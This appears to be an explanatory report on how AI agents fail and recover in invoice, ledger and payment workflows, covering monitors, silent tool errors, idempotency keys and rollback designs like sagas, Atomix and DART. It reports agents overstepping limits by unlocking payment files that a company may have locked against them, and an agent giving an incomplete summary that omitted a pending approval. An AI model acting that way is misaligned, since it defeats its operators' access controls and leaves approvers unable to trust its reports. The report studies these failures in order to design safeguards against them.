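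A monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut wrong ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. It used a stronger model to watch for errors, and code to check that the values in the answer appeared in the tools' output and to recalculate totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. With partial data, though, wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor started only after an error message, and recalculating would not have exposed the wrong total of $32,000, because that is the sum of the rows the agent received. Comparing the number of rows received with the number in the table would have shown that some were missing.

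The two studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that stopping agents from reasoning before they acted raised the rate of wrong answers from 17.3% to 25.6%. In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. Kraishan counted only problems that the agent mentioned, so a model that noticed a problem but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

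Some recoveries would be unwelcome in an accounting system, such as unlocking a payment file that the company may have locked to keep the agent out. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success on locked files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%.

### When a second attempt helps

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested quiet binding errors. In one task, Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the tool returned that amount for Store A. The original table stayed correct, so an agent could check the tool's answer against it. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, such changes lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points.

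Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of the altered tasks in one attempt. Starting again without seeing the first answer raised this to 100%, while passing the first answer to a verifier gave 90%. But the fault occurred only once per task, so the second attempt could get clean data. In a separate test, fresh attempts were right 48 times out of 48 when the new data was clean, and 0 out of 48 when it was corrupted in the same way. Retrying therefore helps only if the fault does not recur.

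A tool can also leave it unclear whether an action worked. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 12 tasks that change records, including matching invoices to purchase orders and posting them. The first attempt at the key action returned a status such as "submitted", but the action had taken effect in only half of the runs.

Agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the action had worked, close to the 70 of 180 they completed with clear replies. When the action had not worked, they completed 14 of 180. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the record nor successfully retried the action. Checking the record before retrying is the safe choice because a blind retry can post an entry or make a payment twice.

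All of these experiments measure what agents do after a fault, not how often faults occur. *Bench2Robust* (2026), for example, sets the failure rate of tool calls at 40% as a stress test, not as an estimate of real conditions.

### Measured decline over longer tasks

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* measured success at different task lengths. Its hardest test required an agent to follow a hidden chain by making a tool call at each link. These are four of the nine models.

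| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

Qwen succeeded on 87% of eight-step tasks but only 13% of 16-step tasks. If its steps were independent, 87% success over eight steps would mean about 98.3% reliability per step, and 76% success over 16. A per-step figure from short tasks would therefore have greatly overestimated its success on longer ones. On APIFlow-Bench, the same method would have underestimated success, because long chains did better than independence predicts. The models are old and each figure seems to rest on about 15 trials, so the shape of the decline matters more than the exact numbers.

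The paper's projections are unreliable. It reports an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

Part of the decline comes from agents building on their own mistakes. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with either a correct history or the history they had produced themselves. By the sixth step, earlier mistakes had made the models roughly 70% less accurate than they were with a correct history.

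Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, explain a related problem with the example of an accounts payable agent that reconciles 20,000 invoice lines with purchase orders. For each line, the agent has to find the supplier's terms, calculate an adjustment and update the right ledger entry. If it skips one invoice, it may attach every later adjustment to the wrong record.

The tests used simpler versions of this work, such as sums, sorting and lookups on long lists. As the combined input and output grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, average accuracy fell by 62.8%. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 90.9% of records correct to 55.4%. At the longest length, it got every record right in 17.1% of documents, and four of the seven models did not get every record right in any document.

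Removing the row numbers lowered accuracy on lookups by 66.4% at that length. In the sorting task, models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong items. Similarly, an accounting agent could calculate a discount correctly but use another supplier's invoice, and a check of the arithmetic would miss the error.

The models had to write out everything with reasoning switched off and no tools. An agent that runs a program over the 20,000 lines would avoid much of the problem. If the model has to read each line itself, Willette and colleagues recommend giving rows fixed numbers and saving the work in sections. With 100 batches of 200 invoices, and a count and total for each batch, a skipped invoice means redoing one batch, or 1% of the work.

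### Placing checks between invoice and payment

For each failed run, Claude also listed the controls that could have addressed the error. An independent reviewer who reads the evidence the agent ignored could have done so in 74% of the runs, fixing the task's requirements at the start in 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the outside world before acting in 43%. The most direct remedy was most often a rule against storing a fact without its source. An invoice workflow can include all four controls.

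| Step | Check | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Load the approval rules now in force | The outdated $50,000 limit | A mistake in the current rules |
| Read the invoice | Require a supplier, number, date, currency and total, each with its place in the document | A missing invoice number | A subtotal recorded as the total |
| Match the order | Compare invoice, order and delivery record, and stop at any open flag | An overcharge or a pending approval | An order that was wrong from the start |
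| Post to the ledger | Search for the same supplier and invoice number, then read the new entry back | A duplicate invoice, or a "submitted" entry that never posted | The wrong expense account |
| Approve | Have a person open the documents and flags | The wrong expense account | Anything the person overlooks |
| Pay | Confirm that the invoice is approved and unpaid and that the bank details match a verified record | A second payment | False details already in that record |
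| Reconcile | Match each payment to the bank statement and its invoice | A payment recorded against the wrong invoice | The wrong expense account, if the approver missed it |

Ordinary code can do most of this, but not the approval. The early checks matter most because the agent can still correct a misread invoice by reading it again. After payment, the company has to get its money back or record a compensating entry.

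*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a case in which a second agent found that the first had left out invoice numbers, dates and totals while extracting data from PDFs. The resulting tables would have had all the right columns, but some important cells would have been blank. The case involved only nine invoices, and code that rejects blank fields would have found the same gaps.

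The matching and payment checks also need to allow for legitimate differences. *FinRCA-Bench* (2026) has 1,500 cases with a planted failure, such as a duplicate invoice or a payment without a valid invoice, and 750 harmless cases that look suspicious. These include small differences within tolerance, scheduled part-payments and single payments that settle several invoices. A checker that flagged every mismatch would wrongly flag all of these, and such cases probably far outnumber failures in a real ledger.

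In the $45,000 case, the approver would read in the agent's summary that the supplier was approved and the order matched, both of which were true. The harness could instead list every flag that the agent's searches returned but the summary left out. The approver would then see that a procurement approval was still pending before releasing the money.

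## Recovering after a payment or posting has gone out: SagaLLM and related designs

An agent asks a bank to pay a supplier $500 for an approved invoice, and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. The bank may have made the payment, or it may never have received the request. The agent sees the same timeout either way, so resending the request could pay the supplier twice, and not resending it could leave the supplier unpaid.

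### Four responses to a lost confirmation

| Response | If the payment went through | If it didn't | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | Pays twice | Pays once | Nothing stops the duplicate |
| Send it again with the same idempotency key | The bank returns the first result | Pays once | The bank ignores keys or has deleted this one |
| Ask the bank for the payment's status first | The agent finds the payment and stops | The agent finds nothing and pays | The first request is still on its way |
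| Ask a person | The person finds the payment in the bank's records | The person releases a new payment | The supplier waits, and the person may look too early |

Suppose an agent sends 100 suppliers $500 each and loses the confirmations, and only half of the payments went through. Retrying all 100 without checking would send out an extra $25,000, while retrying none would leave 50 suppliers unpaid.

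A status query is easy to run, but it can miss a payment request that is still queued. If the request waits for 30 seconds and the agent checks after ten, the agent will find no payment and send a second request, and the bank will carry out both. The agent should therefore reuse the original key when it retries, even after a query finds no payment. If the bank doesn't support keys, or the payment's status stays unclear, the harness should stop and ask a person.

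### Why a reworded request can pay twice

An idempotency key works only if the retry uses the same key. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes each request from scratch, so a key derived from the retry may not match the original. For example, if the harness calculates the key from the request's text, "Pay Acme $500 for invoice 1041" and a retry worded "Settle invoice 1041: USD 500.00 to Acme" produce different keys, and the bank treats them as separate payments. The Ramp harness's retry guard would also miss the duplicate, because it blocks only identical calls.

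In the safer design, the harness handles the key instead of the model. It creates the key before the first attempt, stores it with the invoice and attaches it to every retry. The key could be based on "invoice 1041, first payment". Using only the supplier and the amount would be too broad, because the bank would treat next month's $500 bill from the same supplier as a repeat and not pay it.

Without a key or some other distinguishing mark, the bank can't reliably tell a repeat from a genuine second payment either. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proves this for messages that restart a paused workflow, and the same reasoning applies to payments. Suppose two identical requests arrive, and the bank treats the second as a repeat with probability p. It will wrongly ignore a share p of genuine second payments and wrongly carry out a share 1 − p of repeats. These two error rates add up to 100%,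 so at least one must be 50% or more.

### Why restoring the agent doesn't recall the money

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context and the changes the agent has made in the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by cutting its later part, but it can undo outside changes only partly, depending on the action. If the harness restores the agent to a point before the $500 payment, the context no longer includes the payment. The invoice then appears approved but unpaid, and the agent may pay it again.

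Khan tested what five agent frameworks do when a workflow stops and restarts, counting each step's effects outside the framework's own saved state. The widely used LangGraph didn't repeat finished steps when a workflow resumed after a pause for approval, but it did repeat them after a crash, even when it had already saved their results. Pydantic-graph couldn't resume after a crash partway through a step, which prevents duplicates but leaves the work undone.

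CrewAI repeated a finished step in Khan's test, although according to its documentation a restored run won't repeat completed work. The duplicate would be especially hard to notice because CrewAI rebuilt the saved total from the starting values, so the total was still correct. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the workflow's own records looked correct.

A single approval can also release several payments, for example if one process seems to have stalled and a replacement picks up the same approved step. In Khan's most extreme test, 16 processes resumed one approved step at the same moment, and LangGraph ran the step 16 times. This happened in all ten runs on each of two databases. The risk lasts about as long as the step takes to run, so a slow payment service makes it worse.

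Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before the step starts. Only one claim can succeed, and the step ran once in each of the ten runs on each database. The repair is off by default because inspecting a paused workflow can also use up the approval. DBOS, an engine designed to survive crashes, passed every test that Khan ran on it, but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's own storage to act on an approval.

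These tests show that the failures can happen in particular versions, but not how often they happen in practice. Even a framework that never repeats finished steps would need idempotency keys, because if a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, the framework has no record that the payment finished.

### Sagas: undoing a workflow in reverse

The saga pattern comes from a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem on long database transactions. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to AI agents. A saga divides a long job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system compensates the completed steps in reverse order:

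Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose a company has already recorded the supplier's bill, so its ledger shows that it owes $500. Paying the bill takes three steps.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve the invoice for payment | Withdraw the approval |
| 2 | Debit accounts payable and credit cash, $500 each | Debit cash and credit accounts payable, $500 each |
| 3 | Pay the supplier | Ask the supplier for a refund |

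If the bank rejects the payment because the supplier has closed its account, the harness reverses the ledger entry and then withdraws the approval. The books again correctly show a debt of $500. If step 2 had recorded the bill itself, an automatic reversal would have removed a debt the company still owes, so someone who understands the accounting has to choose each compensation.

If the harness treats a lost confirmation as a rejection when the payment went through, it will reverse a correct entry. The ledger will then show the supplier as unpaid, and the next payment run may send another $500. The harness has to find out what happened in step 3 before it compensates anything.

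### When the compensation fails

The reversal in step 2 can fail, for instance because the accounting period has closed and the ledger rejects new entries. The books then record a payment that the supplier never received. If the harness goes on to withdraw the approval, the person who investigates will find a payment entry with no matching payment or approval.

Retrying the reversal is reasonable, but the reversal needs its own idempotency key so that the ledger doesn't post it twice and leave cash $500 too high. After a few failed attempts, the harness should stop and report which steps it has completed, which it has undone and which it couldn't undo.

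Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested whether their system for managing agents' tool calls correctly reports failed compensations. In one test, compensations had a 30% chance of failing. The system failed to undo something in 43 of 600 transactions, and it identified all 43. With that reporting switched off, it failed to undo something in 36 of another 600 but reported all 600 as clean.

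### Reversing entries

Accountants have long corrected mistakes by adding compensating entries instead of deleting the wrong ones. If a bookkeeper posts a $500 repair bill to office equipment, they usually add one entry that cancels the original and another that records the repair as an expense. The balances are then correct, and a reviewer can still see the mistake.

Some reversing entries are planned in advance. In the earlier example, a company recorded $5,000 of legal work in March and received the bill in April. On April 1, the bookkeeper can reverse the accrual by debiting the liability and crediting legal expense. April's legal expense is then −$5,000. When the bill arrives, the bookkeeper records it in the usual way, which brings the expense to zero. Without the reversal, the company might count the same work in both months.

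A reversal corrects the ledger from the date it is posted. If an agent posts a false $500 expense in March and reverses it in April, March's profit is $500 too low and April's is $500 too high. If the company has already published its March accounts, it has to decide whether the error is large enough to restate them.

### Effects that compensation can't fully undo

A company can publish a corrected figure, but investors may already have bought or sold shares because of the wrong one. A mistaken trade is easier to reverse, but doing so costs money. If an agent mistakenly buys 1,000 shares at $20 and sells them at $19.40 after someone notices, the sale closes the position at a loss of $600 plus fees.

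Recovering a settled payment may depend on the recipient. The supplier might refund the $500, offer to deduct it from the next bill, or refuse. It might also have gone out of business. A ledger entry recording the $500 as owed by the supplier makes the books accurate but doesn't recover the money.

For these effects, it is better to put the irreversible step last, after the steps that can fail. In the three-step workflow, a failed approval or posting then stops the process before any money leaves.

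### What SagaLLM adds to the saga pattern

A traditional saga follows a fixed workflow that a programmer wrote in advance, while an AI agent may change its plan partway through. SagaLLM therefore keeps three kinds of record outside the agents:

- The objects they are working on, such as bookings.
- Each step's inputs, outputs, status and stated reasons, along with the action that would undo it.
- Which steps depend on which others, and under what conditions.

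The dependency records let SagaLLM identify the steps that a failure affects. For example, if someone withdraws the approval for invoice 1041, the records should show that the payment depended on that approval.

Separate validation agents check the work. Some checks cover a single agent's output, such as whether it has the right format and stays within the stated limits. Others test whether agents are using consistent facts and whether earlier steps are complete. If an output fails a serious check, SagaLLM rejects it and starts the compensations. Chang and Geng give the validators very little text to read because they found that models tended to lose track of constraints during long tasks.

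The tests took place in March 2025 and used four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding. None involved accounting or required an agent to reverse a real transaction. Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 made plans, then revised them after a disruption. When a relative's flight was three hours late, Claude's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and moved dinner past its deadline.

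In the wedding problem, DeepSeek lost track of a completed action. After a traffic alert at 1:00 pm, it planned for a driver to leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had arrived there at 12:40. A finance agent that made the same mistake could schedule a payment it had already made. SagaLLM addresses this with a log of completed actions that replanning can't change.

The evidence that SagaLLM recovers better is weak. Chang and Geng give no recovery rates and don't count successful or failed compensations. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but they also describe o1's revised plan as feasible. The paper is more useful for learning what to record than for judging how well the method works.

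### Atomix: holding the payment until the end

A saga lets each effect happen and compensates for it later if necessary. Atomix instead holds back effects that nobody can undo. It lets the agent post the ledger entry immediately, because a reversal can cancel it. When the agent asks to pay the supplier, Atomix queues the payment and notifies the agent. It releases the payment only after the other steps have succeeded and no earlier work on the same records is outstanding. If the workflow fails first, Atomix discards the request without sending it to the bank.

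Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with emails that should not go out. They created five situations, such as a failed tool or a timeout, and ran each 100 times. Atomix sent none of the 500 emails, a saga sent 400, and a system that restored a checkpoint and replayed the work sent 200. All three sent another 500 emails that should have gone out.

The saga failed every time in four of the five situations and never in the fifth, so its 80% failure rate mainly reflects which situations the researchers chose. Atomix also depends on correct labels. When the researchers labelled email as reversible, 300 of the 500 emails went out.

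Another experiment tested lost confirmations directly. GPT-4.1 handled simulated retail customer service tasks in which each tool call had a 10% chance of taking effect but returning an error. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or unfinished compensations.

| Recovery method | Clean successes in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 63% |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 57% |
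| Saga | 43% |
| No protection | 30% |

With 30 runs each, the gap between Atomix and checkpoint replay is only two tasks and could easily be chance. Even Atomix's lead over the saga is uncertain. Atomix succeeded in only six of ten runs without injected faults, so most of its remaining failures probably came from the agent itself.

Atomix added 0.0077 milliseconds per step, while a typical tool call takes at least 50 milliseconds. Programmers had to write about 17 lines of code per tool to use it. Two older methods also stopped all 500 unwanted emails, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines per tool.

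Holding a payment back doesn't ensure that it's correct. In another test, Atomix carried out all 22 actions that broke a rule of the task, and blocked them only when the researchers added a separate check. A $5,000 payment for a $500 invoice could pass through Atomix if every step ran without an error. The bank's confirmation can also get lost after Atomix releases the payment, so the request still needs a key. And if a workflow includes two payments, the first may go through and the second fail, because Atomix can't guarantee that actions in two outside services both succeed or both fail.

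### DART: refusing an unsafe rollback

A harness can save time by restoring only the step that failed, but later steps may already have used its result. Suppose an agent reads an invoice total of $500, then posts and pays it. The harness then detects that the reading step used an outdated invoice and reruns the step, which returns $450. The agent now has the right total, but the ledger entry and the payment are still for $500.

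*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks for this conflict before restoring a step. It blocks the rollback if a later, committed step used the step's result, or if the rollback would go back past an effect that the system's rules don't allow it to undo. Otherwise it restores the latest safe checkpoint for that step.

In one scheduling test, DART recovered in 1.1 seconds by repeating one step, while starting again took 29 steps and 34.7 seconds. DART also succeeded in all of a set of similar cases where restoring a LangGraph checkpoint always failed. In a wider check of 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and Yang and colleagues judged none of the 35 unsafe. With so few cases, the true rate of unsafe rollbacks could be as high as about 10%.

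When DART blocks a rollback, it restarts the whole task. In a payment workflow, this would send another $500 unless the new request carried the old key, so restarting is not "always safe but wasteful" there, as Yang and colleagues describe it. After a payment, a blocked rollback should lead to a status query or a person's review.

DART also needs people to specify in advance where each step ends, what later steps use and which effects the system may undo. It responds only to visible failures such as timeouts and missing inputs, so it wouldn't help with the many errors that agents never notice.

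### How rarely researchers build or test rollback

Work like this is unusual. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's memory, so even fewer can undo outside effects such as payments.

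Benchmarks give researchers little reason to build recovery into agents. Ding and colleagues note that two well-known tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent took the right action, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. Mohammadi and colleagues used τ-bench for their retail tasks, but had to add the faults and the check for leftover effects themselves. The survey focuses on research into agents' memory, so it barely covers how often banks and accounting software companies build recovery into their systems.

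### What to log before paying

Ding and colleagues argue that a system must record how to trace and undo an action when the agent takes it. For the $500 payment, the harness should save the following before it contacts the bank:

- The idempotency key and the exact request, including the payee, bank account, amount and currency.
- The invoice, approval and ledger entry behind the payment, with the versions of the documents that the agent used.
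- Any reference needed to ask the bank for the payment's status.
- How to cancel or recover the payment, the deadline for doing so and who can authorise it.
- Any later steps that will depend on the payment.
- A status of "about to send", which the harness changes to "confirmed" when the bank replies.

The order matters because the harness could crash at any point.

| When the harness crashes | Status in the log | Has the bank paid? | What the restarted harness should do |
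|---|---|---|---|
| Before it writes the log entry | None | No | Begin the payment step |
| After the entry, before sending | About to send | No | Query the bank, then send with the saved key |
| After the bank pays, before the reply | About to send | Yes | Query the bank and record the payment |
| After it records the reply | Confirmed | Yes | Continue with the next step |

The log looks the same in the second and third cases, but it contains the key and reference the harness needs to find out which one occurred. If the harness wrote its first entry only after the bank replied, the third case would look like the first, and the restarted agent would pay again.

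Mohammadi and colleagues stopped a version of Atomix 50 times at each of four similar points and found no duplicate effects. The test used one program and one local database, so it doesn't show that the method works across several machines.

The harness also has to keep this log separate from the state it restores. If it rolls back the log together with the agent's memory, it will erase the only record that it sent the payment.
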